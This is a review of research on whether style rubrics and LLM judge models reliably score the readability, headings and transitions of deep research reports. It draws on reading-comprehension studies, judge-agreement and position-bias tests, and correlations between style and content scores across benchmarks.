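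This is the reverse cohesion effect. McNamara and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the text, which force knowledgeable readers to work out the connections and so process the material more actively. The advantage was mainly in problem solving, inference questions and a task in which students sorted key words. But all the students recalled more from the coherent text, according to Editing Research's *How less clarity could improve active processing* (2022). Even an expert might therefore prefer the explicit version of a report when reading it for facts.

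The effect is also less dependable than its fame suggests. Long and colleagues found three patterns in McNamara and her colleagues' published results on deeper understanding. In some cases, coherence made no difference. In others, knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text while the rest were unaffected. In the remaining cases, coherence had opposite effects on the two groups. Reading skill also seems to matter. In a later experiment with 143 college students, the low-cohesion text helped only knowledgeable readers with weaker comprehension skills, while skilled readers with the same knowledge did better with the cohesive text.

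It is also hard to tell which change to the text was responsible. McNamara and colleagues made their texts more coherent by replacing pronouns with nouns and adding explanations and topic headings, so their result doesn't show the effect of transitions alone. Long and colleagues made a different kind of change in stories about *Star Trek*, which they gave to 108 students. The less coherent versions called one character "Geordi", "LaForge" and "the chief engineer" without explaining that these were the same person. A newcomer to the series might think there were three people, though a fan would hardly notice. Text like this would lose marks on Chen and colleagues' last question, which requires one name for each term.

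McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), including McNamara, looked for the effect again in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, with 511 high school students. The students took a reading test on either ecosystems or women's suffrage. The researchers had added connecting words and repeated terms to the texts to raise cohesion, or removed them to lower it. On ecosystems, students averaged 46.1% with high cohesion and 45.3% with low cohesion. On suffrage, the averages were 33.9% and 34.4%. Prior knowledge strongly predicted the scores, but cohesion made little difference, and its effect did not depend on what students already knew.

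McCarthy and colleagues give possible reasons. They had not matched their edits to the test questions, so some changes may have been irrelevant to the answers, and the test guided students through the material. Their analysis was also preliminary. Still, 511 is a large sample for this kind of experiment, and the result makes it hard to argue that benchmarks should penalise transitions in text for expert readers.

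Which connecting words a text uses may matter more than how many it uses. Kleijn, Pander Maat and Sanders (2019), in *Comprehension Effects of Connectives Across Texts, Readers, and Coherence Relations*, added and removed connectives in 20 authentic Dutch texts and tested comprehension by having 794 adolescents fill in missing words. Causal connectives such as "because" and contrastive ones such as "but" improved comprehension, while additive ones, the group that includes "also" and "furthermore", reduced it. These effects went in the same direction for good and poor readers and came mostly from the difficult texts.

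In *Connectives and layout as processing signals*, an experiment that tracked school pupils' eye movements, connectives also sped up reading. So transitions probably help, especially in hard passages, but only if they express a real relation between ideas. A program that counts linking words would reward "furthermore" and "because" equally. Chen and colleagues' question is better because it requires transitions that explain why the next part follows, though a judge model could still accept "furthermore" as one.

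How people read also affects whether connections between sentences help them. Ozuru, Briner and colleagues (2010), in *Contributions of Self-Explanation to Comprehension of High- and Low-Cohesion Texts*, had people explain a text to themselves as they read. They answered questions about the text better when it had fewer connections between neighbouring sentences. Few people explain a research report to themselves as they read, so it seems unwise to leave out connections in the hope that they will.

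### Sentence rhythm

Ben Avraham and colleagues give marks for rhythm, but there seems to be no experiment showing that people understand or remember more when sentence lengths vary.

Related work addresses the question only indirectly. *Writing for the Reader's Brain* (2024), a guide for writers, explains that readers hear words internally and perceive rhythm mainly through differences in sentence length and openings. If so, readers would notice variety, but it would not necessarily help them. *Linguistic rhythm guides parsing decisions in written sentence comprehension* (Kentner, 2012) found that rhythm affects how silent readers work out the grammar of a sentence. That finding concerns stress within a sentence and does not directly address whether a long sentence should follow a short one.

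Barón's *Influence of Paragraph-Level Rhythmic Regularity on the Process of Memorization and Comprehension* describes a planned experiment to measure comprehension and memory of texts with no, medium or high rhythmic regularity. The experiment would test regularity of stress rather than variety in sentence length, so even a clear result would not settle what the rubric should reward. For now, a rubric score for rhythm measures taste, though variety may well make prose more pleasant, which is a good reason to want it.

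### Ease of reading, truth and marks

Features that make a text easier to read could also make it more convincing, which is a worry if the text is wrong. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in easily visible blue or red, and others were in colours that were harder to see. The students judged the easily visible statements true more often, but the effect was small (about d = 0.13).

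Making text easier to read may not make people more likely to believe it. Aktepe and Heck (2024), in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. After combining their data with earlier studies, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought. Neither study tested headings or fluent sentences, and single statements about cities are very unlike a cited report. It would be premature to say that good formatting makes people believe false claims.

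There is better evidence that presentation changes how people rate a text. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) found that the speed at which AI-generated text appeared on the screen affected reading comfort and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, perceived quality. Many participants liked a speed that let them read along, but that speed varied from person to person.

Trained graders don't necessarily reward what makes a text easy to read, either. For *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality* (2010), McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy collected 120 argumentative essays by first-year students at Mississippi State University and had five experienced writing tutors grade them from 1 to 6. A program called Coh-Metrix calculated 26 measures of cohesion, half for connecting words and half for overlap between sentences. None differed between the better and the worse essays, and none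 correlated with the grades.

The better essays had more varied vocabulary, rarer words and more words before the main verb (4.89 on average, against 4.06), all of which tend to make a text harder to read. Average sentence length was almost the same in both groups. McNamara and colleagues suggest that graders may value sophisticated language as a sign of skill, and the tutors were skilled readers who might not have found it difficult.

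This is weak evidence that difficulty earns marks, though. Those three measures correctly sorted only 28 of 40 test essays into better and worse. In a larger sample, *Natural language processing in an intelligent writing strategy tutoring system* found that they explained only 6% of the variation in marks. Still, the finding about cohesion suggests that a judge model that agrees with human graders may not reward what helps readers.

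### Tests with model-written text

Most recent experiments with model-written text change more than the format. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions simplified by a language model, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. The 31 texts covered subjects from biomedicine to law. The researchers conclude that language models can make complex information easier to understand, and their results held whether or not people could look back at the text. But simplifying a text changes its words and sentences together, so the results can't be attributed to any single feature.

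Simplifying can also remove information that readers need, and a style score would not reveal that loss. The survey *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which people with strong comprehension skills understood AI-generated summaries less accurately than the original text. The researchers attribute this to the critical details that such summaries often leave out.

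*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) comes closer to testing format. Eighteen graduate students answered questions using reasoning from four language models, presented as a graph, a vote or a debate. The overall answer to each question was the same in all three formats. Comprehension was 82% with the graph, 82% with the vote and 79% with the debate, and the differences were not significant. The students rated the graph 0.9 points less effortful than the vote on a five-point scale. With only 36 trials per format, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference in comprehension, and the formats probably differed in content as well as layout.

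None of these experiments varied headings or bullets. The most direct test of the reader claim would give people the same deep research report with and without them, but no one seems to have run it yet.

### One rubric for different readers

On current evidence, headings help most when people want to see how a text is organised or are new to its topics. Lists help people scan parallel items, and connecting words that show cause or contrast help with difficult passages. A fixed rubric could reward all of these uses, provided that the judge model can identify each feature's purpose in the text.

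A single style score could not suit every reader. If a report explains how two medicines interact, a patient may need every step of the mechanism spelled out, while a pharmacist may only want the maximum dose and would have to read past the explanation to find it. The report gets the same style score for both. Writing criteria for each task, as Du and colleagues do, would help only if the task described the reader, and people rarely state in a research question how much they already know.

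Stating connections explicitly is still a sensible default, because people who request a report usually know less about its subject than the report covers. There is only weak evidence that explicit text hurts experts much. Whether bullets help depends on the passage, so there is no similar default for them.

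## How far judge models agree with people and with themselves

A rubric with sensible questions about headings and transitions can still produce poor scores if the judge model answers them badly. The usual check is to have people assess some of the same reports and count how often the judge model agrees with them. Published agreement rates range from about 15% to 97.5%, partly because the studies gave people very different tasks. In one study, a reviewer chose between two anonymous reports, while in another, people read the judge model's scores and said whether they seemed reasonable.

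### Eighty pairs of reports

Wu and colleagues give the most useful figures on style, because they report readability separately from overall quality. For *CompareDR*, a member of the project team compared 80 pairs of deep research reports, two pairs for each of the benchmark's 40 questions. This reviewer saw the question, definitions of the five dimensions and two anonymous reports, but no machine scores. The reviewer picked one report or called a tie for overall quality and for each dimension.

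The evaluator, which relies mainly on GPT-5.5, made the same overall choice on 69 of the 80 pairs (86.25%) and the same readability choice on 54 (67.5%). The other dimensions ranged from 58.75% for evidence to 78.75% for reasoning. With only 80 pairs, the readability figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so its rank among the five dimensions is unreliable.

Overall agreement is higher than agreement on any single dimension. One likely reason is that the overall result combines about 27 criteria per question, so mistakes on some of them cancel out, while the readability score combines only about three. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that the readability score is right.

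Only one person made these choices, so there is no way to tell how often a second reader would have agreed. This matters because readability is partly a matter of taste, and experts often disagree about whole reports too. An evaluator that matches one person on 67.5% of pairs might be doing as well as another person would, or much worse.

Ties also affect the agreement figures. The reviewer called seven of the 80 pairs a tie overall, and the evaluator missed all seven. On the 73 pairs where the reviewer had a preference, the evaluator matched it on 69 (about 95%) and chose the opposite report on four. An evaluator that always named a winner could not have agreed with the reviewer on more than 91.25% of this sample. For someone choosing between two systems, preferring the worse report is a more serious mistake than preferring one of two equals, but the agreement rate counts both the same.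 The 67.5% agreement on readability doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, so the 26 mismatches could be mostly pairs that only one of the two called a tie, or mostly pairs where they preferred opposite reports.

The detailed criteria may not have contributed much to the overall figure. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 only the two full reports and general definitions of the dimensions, it matched 67 of the 80 pairs, two fewer than the full method. The sample is too small to show whether that difference is real.

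### Swapping the order

A judge model should also agree with itself. Wu and colleagues ran every pairwise judgment in *CompareDR* in both orders and checked whether the outcome stayed the same. It did in 91.11% of all 6,783 cases, but in only 87.18% of those about readability. Without the readability cases, the overall figure would be about 93.4%, so the evaluator was inconsistent about twice as often on readability as on everything else.

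A smaller trial with ten questions compared three judge models. It also gave each model identical inputs twice in the same order.

| Judge model | Same outcome when repeated | Same outcome when swapped, content | Same outcome when swapped, readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.4% | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 92.6% | 93.1% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.1% | 92.5% | 63.8% |

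Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed its choice on readability 20 times when the order of the reports was swapped, and each time it had picked whichever report came first. Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed this, because a model that always favours the first report gives the same answer every time. The readability column is based on only about 60 comparisons per model, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 30 points between content and readability.

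Readability itself may not be the cause, though. The evaluator judges content from relevant passages and a prepared list of differences between the reports, but for readability it receives both full reports and has to find the differences itself. Long inputs could make any judgment less consistent, and the trial can't separate the effect of length from that of the criterion. The reports may also have been closer in readability than in content, so that their order determined the verdict more often.

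*CompareDR* runs each comparison in both orders and averages the results, which mostly cancels a preference for the report shown first. The averaged judgments also hardly ever contradict one another, with only 0.3% of the groups of three systems forming a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. However, a pair whose outcome depended on position contributes almost nothing to the score.

The choice of judge model can also change the ranking. On 20 questions, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash ranked four systems in the same order as GPT-5.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of only 0.4 with GPT-5.5's. Four systems are very few for such a comparison. Du and colleagues also use Gemini 2.5 Pro as their judge, but it scores reports against a reference instead of picking a winner, so the position effect may be smaller there.

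### Reports with a known change

Besides checking whether a judge model matches a person's preference, researchers can change a report's quality on purpose and see whether the score moves in the right direction. Wu and colleagues took one report for each of their 40 questions and planned three revisions, one meant to be better, one worse and one equally good. The plans changed the analysis, synthesis, qualification of claims or presentation, but kept the facts and topics. Three people reviewed the plans, the model Codex Astra carried them out, and people then compared each revision with its original.

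The people who checked the changes confirmed the intended direction in all 120 cases. The changes may have been easy to see, but if the checkers knew the intended direction beforehand, they may also have seen what they expected.

The researchers then compared their full method, which uses pairwise judgments for nearly all the readability criteria, with one that scores each report by itself, with every pairwise criterion turned into a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash was the judge for both. Each method had to classify the revision as better, worse or equal on the dimension the plan had targeted.

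For readability, the full method was right in 21 of 25 cases (84%) and the pointwise method in six (24%). Random guessing would get about eight right. Across the 119 revisions that every method in the study scored, the full method classified overall quality correctly 64.7% of the time and the pointwise method 41.2%. The pointwise method recognised only six of 40 improvements but 29 of 39 equivalent revisions, so it probably missed many changes altogether.

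A five-point scale is likely to miss small differences between reports. A report with competent headings might earn a 4 both before and after a modest improvement, because neither version fits the description of a 3 or a 5. A judge model that sees both versions can instead pick the one with clearer headings. The coarseness of the scale probably also contributes to the ceiling effect in style scores.

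The size of the gap should be treated with caution. With 25 cases, the plausible range is roughly 65% to 94% for the full method and 12% to 43% for the pointwise one. The full method also had more information, because it compared every report with six others on the same question, in both orders. Finally, the researchers decided how large a score difference counted as a real change by picking the cut-off that worked best on these same cases, so both methods would probably get lower figures on new reports.

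Pairwise scoring wasn't better for every type of revision, either. For revisions that targeted evidence, the pointwise method was right in nine of 18 cases and the full method in eight. A judge can often tell whether a source supports a claim without looking at another report.

The 84% also doesn't contradict the 67.5% from the 80 pairs. A difference in presentation stands out between two versions of one report because they share most of their content. Reports from different systems also differ in length, scope and argument, and a reader has to decide how much of that counts as readability.

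Judge models can give steady verdicts yet respond poorly to changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured how steady seven judge models were after changes that should not affect the verdict, and how much they responded to changes that should. At settings where the models were very steady, they averaged 0.945 for steadiness and 0.319 for responsiveness. They tended to detect when a claim became broader but miss when it became more definite. The paper tested changes to claims, not headings, so the numbers don't carry over to style scores, but style scores need the same kind of test.

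In the same work, a fixed set of predictors that used only the surface form of two answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of people's votes on MT-Bench. A judge model could therefore reach that level of agreement without using the content. Wu and colleagues' overall figure of 86.25% is well above that range, but it comes from different texts. Running the same predictors on their 80 pairs would give a fairer comparison.

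### Weaker checks with higher figures

The highest figure comes from a study in which people saw the judge model's scores before giving their own opinion. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked the judge model they used to evaluate DualGraph, the deep research system they describe in *A Tale of Two Graphs*. They sampled five reports from DualGraph and five from OpenAI's system. The judge model had scored these ten reports on 254 criteria in total. Five people with research experience read each report, the reference report, and the judge model's scores and reasons. They then marked each score, together with its reason, as reasonable or unreasonable.

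The five people who reviewed the 254 scores found them reasonable in 97.5% of their individual verdicts, and all five accepted the score on 88.6% of the criteria. Their 32 objections were spread over 29 criteria, so a majority of the five rejected at most one score.

Accepting a score is much easier than arriving at the same one independently. If a judge model gives a report 8 out of 10 for clarity and explains why, a person who would have given it 6 might still call the 8 reasonable. The explanation also draws attention to whatever supports the score. The study by Shi and colleagues shows that the judge model rarely gave scores that people found absurd, but it doesn't show how often people would have chosen the same scores. It also gives no separate figure for readability.

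Fan and colleagues had three experts independently score 120 reports by Qwen's deep research system, but then adjusted the prompts of the judge, GPT-4o, until its scores came close to the experts' averages. The remaining difference averaged 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This average covers comprehensiveness, insight and overall quality as well as structure and fluency, so the error for style alone could be larger or smaller.

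The researchers tuned the prompts on these same reports, so the 0.72 measures how well the tuning worked, not how GPT-4o would do on new reports. It also isn't obviously small. If the experts' averages mostly fell between 2.3 and 3.7, a judge that gave every report a 3 would do just as well.

In a second check, the researchers generated three new reports for each of the 120 queries, had experts rank them, and compared the rankings with those from the judge's quality and redundancy scores. The exact match rate was 61.11%, which can't be a share of the 120 queries because it would equal 73.3 of them. It fits 220 out of 360, but 360 could be the number of reports, of pairs, or of rankings if each expert counts separately. Guessing without ties would match a third of positions, half of pairs or a sixth of complete rankings, so 61.11% could be a modest result or a fairly good one, depending on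 what was counted.

A human check may also cover a part of the benchmark other than the judge's scores. Chen and colleagues, who wrote the ten yes/no questions on presentation, had people rate whether the feedback from their simulated users was natural, specific to the draft and possible to act on, and whether requests about format left the content alone. The feedback scored near the maximum. This supports the revision experiments, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1-mini answers the ten questions as a careful reader would.

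### Structure, content and the effect of ties

Most research on judge models uses answers of a few hundred words at most. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which tests judges on texts that average about 9,250 tokens, or several thousand words. (This is a different group from the one behind the ten yes/no questions.) The benchmark combines six datasets with human judgments, and two of them directly concern style.

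One set contains 640 reports that the researchers collected themselves. At least two people scored each report from 0 to 10 on logical structure, presentation form and bias. Logical structure covers the division into sections, whether headings match their content, and how coherent the reasoning is. Presentation form covers fluency, concision, readability and how text and visuals work together. A third person settled large disagreements. The averaged scores had a reliability of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. If two people scored each report, that corresponds to a reliability of about 0.61 for one person's scores.

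LongJudgeBench merges the three human scores into a weighted total before comparing them with the judges, so its results can't show whether judge models do better on structure or on presentation. On average, the judges put 45% of pairs in the same order as the human total, and the best setup reached 57%.

The other dataset covers 41 computer science topics, each with four surveys of the research, one written by people and three by automated systems. Two experts ranked the four surveys separately for structure and content. Using a rubric, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts on 71.5% of pairs for structure but only 20.3% for content.

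Ties partly explain how accuracy can be as low as 20% on a choice between two surveys. LongJudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the judge and the experts give the same result, so a tie from the judge is wrong whenever the experts had a preference. Suppose the experts rank four surveys from first to fourth, and a judge gives them 8, 8, 8 and 5. No pair is in the wrong order, but three of the six pairs are ties, so the judge's accuracy is 50%. Its rank correlation with the experts, which gives partial credit for ties, would be about 0.77.

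Ties can't explain the whole result, however. GPT-5.2's rank correlation with the experts was 0.56 for structure and −0.34 for content, so on content it tended to rank the surveys in the opposite order from the experts. The benchmark also counts it as an error when a judge fails to return a score, for example because the text is too long for the model. Such failures would probably affect structure and content about equally, since the surveys are the same.

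GPT-5.2 is also an extreme case, so its results alone don't show that judge models can assess structure but not content. With the same rubric, Qwen3-Max reached 80% for structure and 64% for content, and Kimi-K2.6 reached 74% and 62%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better without the rubric, at 71% for structure and 78% for content.

Averaged over the eight judge setups in the study, adding a rubric raised accuracy on structure from 55% to 62% but lowered accuracy on content from 58% to 49%. The rubric may have drawn the judges' attention to features that are easy to check, or its wording may not have captured what the experts valued in a survey's content. Researchers who tested only structure would have concluded that the rubric helped.

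Chen, Dong and colleagues also describe individual reports that scored far too high. One user wanted to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The report contained about 12,000 tokens of general background but only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the main issue. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. The researchers conclude that the judge mistook rich, well-structured text for a real answer. That is plausible, but a single case can't show whether the high score was due to the structure, the length or the judge's lack of chemical knowledge.

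### Whether judges keep criteria apart

A style score is hard to interpret if it also reflects how the judge model rates the content. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of research on judge models, warns that these models often conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance. It treats this as a problem of discriminant validity, the requirement that measures of different things should give different results.

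In an influential early test, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) damaged 1,000 short texts in 18 ways, such as adding spelling mistakes or putting sentences in the wrong order. Each kind of damage targeted one quality of the text. They then had GPT-3.5 score each version on 11 criteria. If the model judged each criterion separately, a spelling mistake would lower the grammar score but not the informativeness score. The table shows how far some of the scores fell.

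| Damage to the text | Grammar | Coherence | Agreement with the source | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| A conflicting fact | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Wrong connecting words | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

GPT-3.5 lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points for a conflicting fact, although the grammar was as good as before. Spelling mistakes had a smaller but still considerable effect on its scores for the other criteria. The last two rows are more worrying for grading transitions. Putting "therefore" and "however" where they made no sense hardly changed the coherence score, which should have fallen most.

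GPT-4 detected more of the intended damage, but grammatical errors and contradictions also affected more of its scores for unrelated qualities. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for grading, did worst on both measures. The texts were at most a few hundred words long, and all three models are now very old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The method is still good, and researchers could easily apply it to the headings and transitions of a full report.

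Later evidence on newer models is less direct. In LongJudgeBench, GPT-5.2's results on structure and content differed so much that a halo effect alone is unlikely to explain them. If a survey's structure decided its content score, the model would rank the surveys in much the same way on both criteria. It could then match the experts well on one and poorly on the other only if the experts' two rankings differed sharply.

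Sunkavalli directly measured the halo effect in 12 judge models that scored pupils' essays, using the correlation that remained between a judge's scores on different criteria after a statistical model had removed the part it could predict. This correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, so some judge models score the criteria much more independently than others.

Human raters also let their score for one trait influence their score for another, often more than judge models do. On one set of essays, the median measure of this halo effect was 0.19 for the judge models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another set, the median was 0.37 for the models, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. No judge model exceeded the more halo-prone human rater on either set. These values depend heavily on the calculation, since the same human raters scored between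 0.00 and 0.26 under a different calibration. A correlation between a judge model's scores for style and content therefore doesn't prove that the model is worse than a person. Even a model that agrees with people may not be scoring style and content separately.

### Longer definitions and yes/no questions

Developers often respond to these problems by writing more detailed criteria, with mixed results. In LongJudgeBench, adding a rubric raised the judges' average accuracy from 55% to 71% on 200 Chinese deep research reports, and from 42% to 48% on the 640 newer reports. Specifying which qualities the human graders had in mind clearly helps a judge model. But accuracy here means agreement with a combined score, so the gains don't show that the model became better at telling the qualities apart.

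Hu and colleagues tested the wording more directly by giving GPT-3.5 five versions of each definition, from a bare term such as "fluent" to a full description with a list of faults. All five versions produced almost the same results, which suggests that the model relied mostly on the name of the criterion. Fuller definitions made it respond somewhat more strongly to the faults it was meant to find and made its scores on different criteria less alike, but unrelated faults still lowered scores.

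Judge models improved slightly and inconsistently when explicitly told to consider only the given criterion, list the faults before scoring, or check their own first answer. Newer models follow instructions better, so the same instructions might work now, but a developer would have to test that.

Scoring one criterion at a time looks more promising, since it halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essays. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tests giving the judge model the whole rubric at once and having it return a verdict on each criterion. This costs less, and much less for long reports, because the model reads each report once instead of ten or twenty times.

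None of these studies gave a judge model the same style criterion both as a yes/no question and as a scale, so the case for yes/no questions rests on reasoning. If a judge likes a report's argument and adds half a point to every style mark, the full half point can end up in a scale score. A yes/no answer would change only if the report was close to the borderline. But most deep research reports have decent headings and transitions, and the borderline cases that separate them are the ones this bias can affect.

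How specific a question is probably matters more than the form of its answer. A judge's general impression of a report can hardly affect the answer to "Do two tables have the same number?", but it can easily affect the answer to "Are the sentences clear and professional?", even if the only possible answers are yes and no.

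## Style scores set beside content and accuracy scores

If style scores measure report quality, they should rise and fall with content scores. Many benchmarks publish both for the same systems, and the systems that lead on style also lead on content in some of the published tables but not in others.

### First drafts with near-perfect presentation

Mr Dre, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, scores each report in four ways. Presentation comes from the ten yes/no questions. Coverage is the share of the required content points that a report contains, with half credit for partial mentions. Citation faithfulness is the share of cited claims that their sources support, and claim groundedness is the share of all claims, cited or not, that have such support. These are the average percentages for first drafts on the 101 questions from ResearchRubrics:

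| Agent | Presentation | Coverage | Citation faithfulness | Claim groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 99.5 | 60.9 | 72.5 | 39.7 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 99.3 | 58.5 | – | – |
| DR Tulu | 98.2 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 46.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 97.9 | 62.3 | 63.6 | 28.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 90.8 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 56.4 |

The evaluation also used questions from two other benchmarks. Across all three sets, presentation scores are about 90% or higher, while coverage ranges from 39% to 80% and groundedness from 29% to 65%. The agents all date from 2025 (OpenAI's uses o4-mini, and LangChain's mostly uses GPT-4.1-mini), so the content scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

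OpenAI's reports on the ResearchRubrics questions contained 73 claims on average. About 30 of these had a citation, and the cited sources supported about 20. The reports scored 97.9% for presentation but 28.8% for groundedness, so a reader can't confirm most of the claims from the reports' own sources. The ungrounded claims aren't necessarily false, because an uncited claim counts as ungrounded even if it is true. Tongyi's agent has the highest presentation score in any of the three sets, 99.9%, although its developers didn't train it to produce citations. Under the ten questions, citations only have to be consistent if a report has them.

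Presentation scores are so close to the maximum that the gap between OpenAI's 97.9% and LangChain's 99.5% is only about 15 failed questions over 101 reports. The scores also hardly change with the difficulty of the research. On the two other question sets, OpenAI's coverage was 42.2% and 68.5%, while its presentation scores were 97.2% and 95.6%.

### A correlation of −0.70

A rank correlation measures whether two scores put systems in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n systems and no ties, the formula is

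ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

The table above lists the five agents in order of presentation, so their presentation ranks are 1 to 5. Their coverage ranks, in the same order, are 3, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The differences are −2, −3, −1, 2 and 4, and their squares sum to 4 + 9 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 34. The rank correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 34) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 204/120 = −0.70.

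This is weak evidence that agents with better presentation cover less of the required content, because with only five agents, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 23% of the time even if the two rankings were unrelated. The correlations for the other two question sets are −0.40 and −0.50, but these are not really separate confirmations, because the agents are the same and one of them has a large effect on all three results.

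That agent is Perplexity's Sonar, which comes last for presentation and first for coverage every time. Without it, the three correlations are −0.40, 0.20 and 0. Chen and colleagues attribute Sonar's coverage partly to the length of its reports, which average 9,452 tokens, about twice as long as the others. They attribute its low presentation score to consistently failing the question about using lists and tables for parallel content. A report that fails only that question scores between 87.5% and 90%, so that question alone can account for nearly all of Sonar's shortfall. If Sonar had come first for presentation instead of last, the correlation on the ResearchRubrics questions would have been +0.30, so the sign of the result may depend on a single yes/no question about lists.

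### A correlation of +0.90

*CompareDR* gives the opposite result for nine newer systems. Wu and colleagues' evidence score covers the quality of a report's sources and how well they support its claims. The table lists the systems by readability, and the squared differences are between their readability and evidence ranks.

| System | Readability (rank) | Evidence (rank) | Squared difference | Reasoning |
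|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 74.52 (1) | 76.55 (3) | 4 | 70.19 |
| ChatGPT | 72.35 (2) | 86.09 (1) | 1 | 74.83 |
| LongCat | 66.61 (3) | 83.60 (2) | 1 | 82.64 |
| MiniMax | 57.63 (4) | 60.85 (5) | 1 | 47.33 |
| GPT Researcher | 46.30 (5) | 59.11 (6) | 1 | 36.35 |
| Claude | 45.33 (6) | 69.58 (4) | 4 | 52.03 |
| DuMate | 44.05 (7) | 50.24 (7) | 0 | 35.08 |
| Gemini | 33.42 (8) | 46.11 (8) | 0 | 35.51 |
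| Qwen | 12.44 (9) | 39.60 (9) | 0 | 16.05 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 12) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 72/720 = +0.90. Unrelated rankings of nine systems would produce a correlation this strong well under 1% of the time. Readability also correlates at 0.87 with reasoning and at 0.80 with responsiveness (how fully a report does what the user asked).

This supports the quality claim much better, but it mostly reflects the difference between strong and weak systems. The bottom three have the same rank on both scores, and without them the correlation falls to 0.66. Among the top three it is −0.50. Kimi beats LongCat by 7.91 points on readability but trails it by 7.05 on evidence and 12.44 on reasoning. The top three's order on reasoning is the reverse of their order on readability. The readability score would therefore have been a bad guide for someone choosing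 among the best few systems, which is probably the choice most people face.

LongCat is an even bigger exception in another set of reports, from seven systems, that Wu and colleagues used for several of their tests. It came first for insight, which combines reasoning and synthesis, and second to last for readability. In that set, readability has a correlation of only 0.43 with insight, but still 0.86 with evidence. (Several of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat.) On a different benchmark, Fan and colleagues found that another system, one of their four commercial ones, did well on coherence and clarity but had the lowest scores for comprehensiveness and insight. They attribute this to a design that favours short, readable reports.

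### How both correlations can hold

Mr Dre's checklist tests whether a report meets a basic standard of style, and nearly all the reports do. *CompareDR* measures which of two reports reads better, so it can separate two reports that would both pass every item on the checklist. Because one report's gain is another's loss in pairwise scoring, the nine readability scores average about 50 and would do so even if every report were excellent. They range from 12 to 75, while four of the five agents on Mr Dre's ResearchRubrics questions are within 1.6 points of one another, close enough that a few borderline answers can change their order.

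The content scores also differ in how they relate to length. Coverage counts the points a report includes, which favours long reports, and Mr Dre has no penalty for length. A long report that puts most of its material into full paragraphs rather than lists could therefore gain on coverage and lose on presentation. *CompareDR*'s evidence score has no such direct link with length.

Newer systems might also be better at combining style with content. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), by Meituan's LongCat team, allows a rough check because it gives results for the same four recent systems on several benchmarks. The benchmarks include DeepResearch Bench II, a successor to Du and colleagues' benchmark, and one that Meituan built for its own use.

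| System | Bench II: presentation | Bench II: information recall | Meituan: presentation | Meituan: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86.98 | 41.97 | 74.64 | 87.10 |
| Gemini | 84.81 | 41.75 | 21.35 | 71.66 |
| LongCat | 83.13 | 46.42 | 52.99 | 87.11 |
| Claude | 81.02 | 44.37 | 53.20 | 80.83 |

The rank correlation between presentation and content is −0.60 on DeepResearch Bench II and +0.40 on Meituan's benchmark. Four systems are too few for either correlation to be strong evidence alone, but both benchmarks tested the same systems, so a change of generation can't explain the difference. Gemini comes second for presentation on one benchmark and last by more than 30 points on the other, so the two presentation scores evidently measure different things. The table also shows that high style scores with much lower content scores are not limited to the 2025 agents.

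Score levels are hard to compare across benchmarks, partly because judge models differ in how strictly they mark. Sunkavalli found that the strictest and most lenient judges' average marks for the same essays differed by 219 points out of 1,000. But a judge that is equally strict with every system wouldn't change their ranking, so strictness alone can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one.

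A halo effect could make readability and evidence scores agree in *CompareDR*, because GPT-5.5 assigns both and a generally favorable judgment of a report may raise each score. Wu and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the judge not to pick an overall winner and copy that verdict to the other criteria, but they don't report how well the instruction works. Sharing a judge doesn't guarantee that style and content scores will agree, since Mr Dre also uses a single judge for everything, GPT-4.1-mini, and its style and content scores are negatively correlated.

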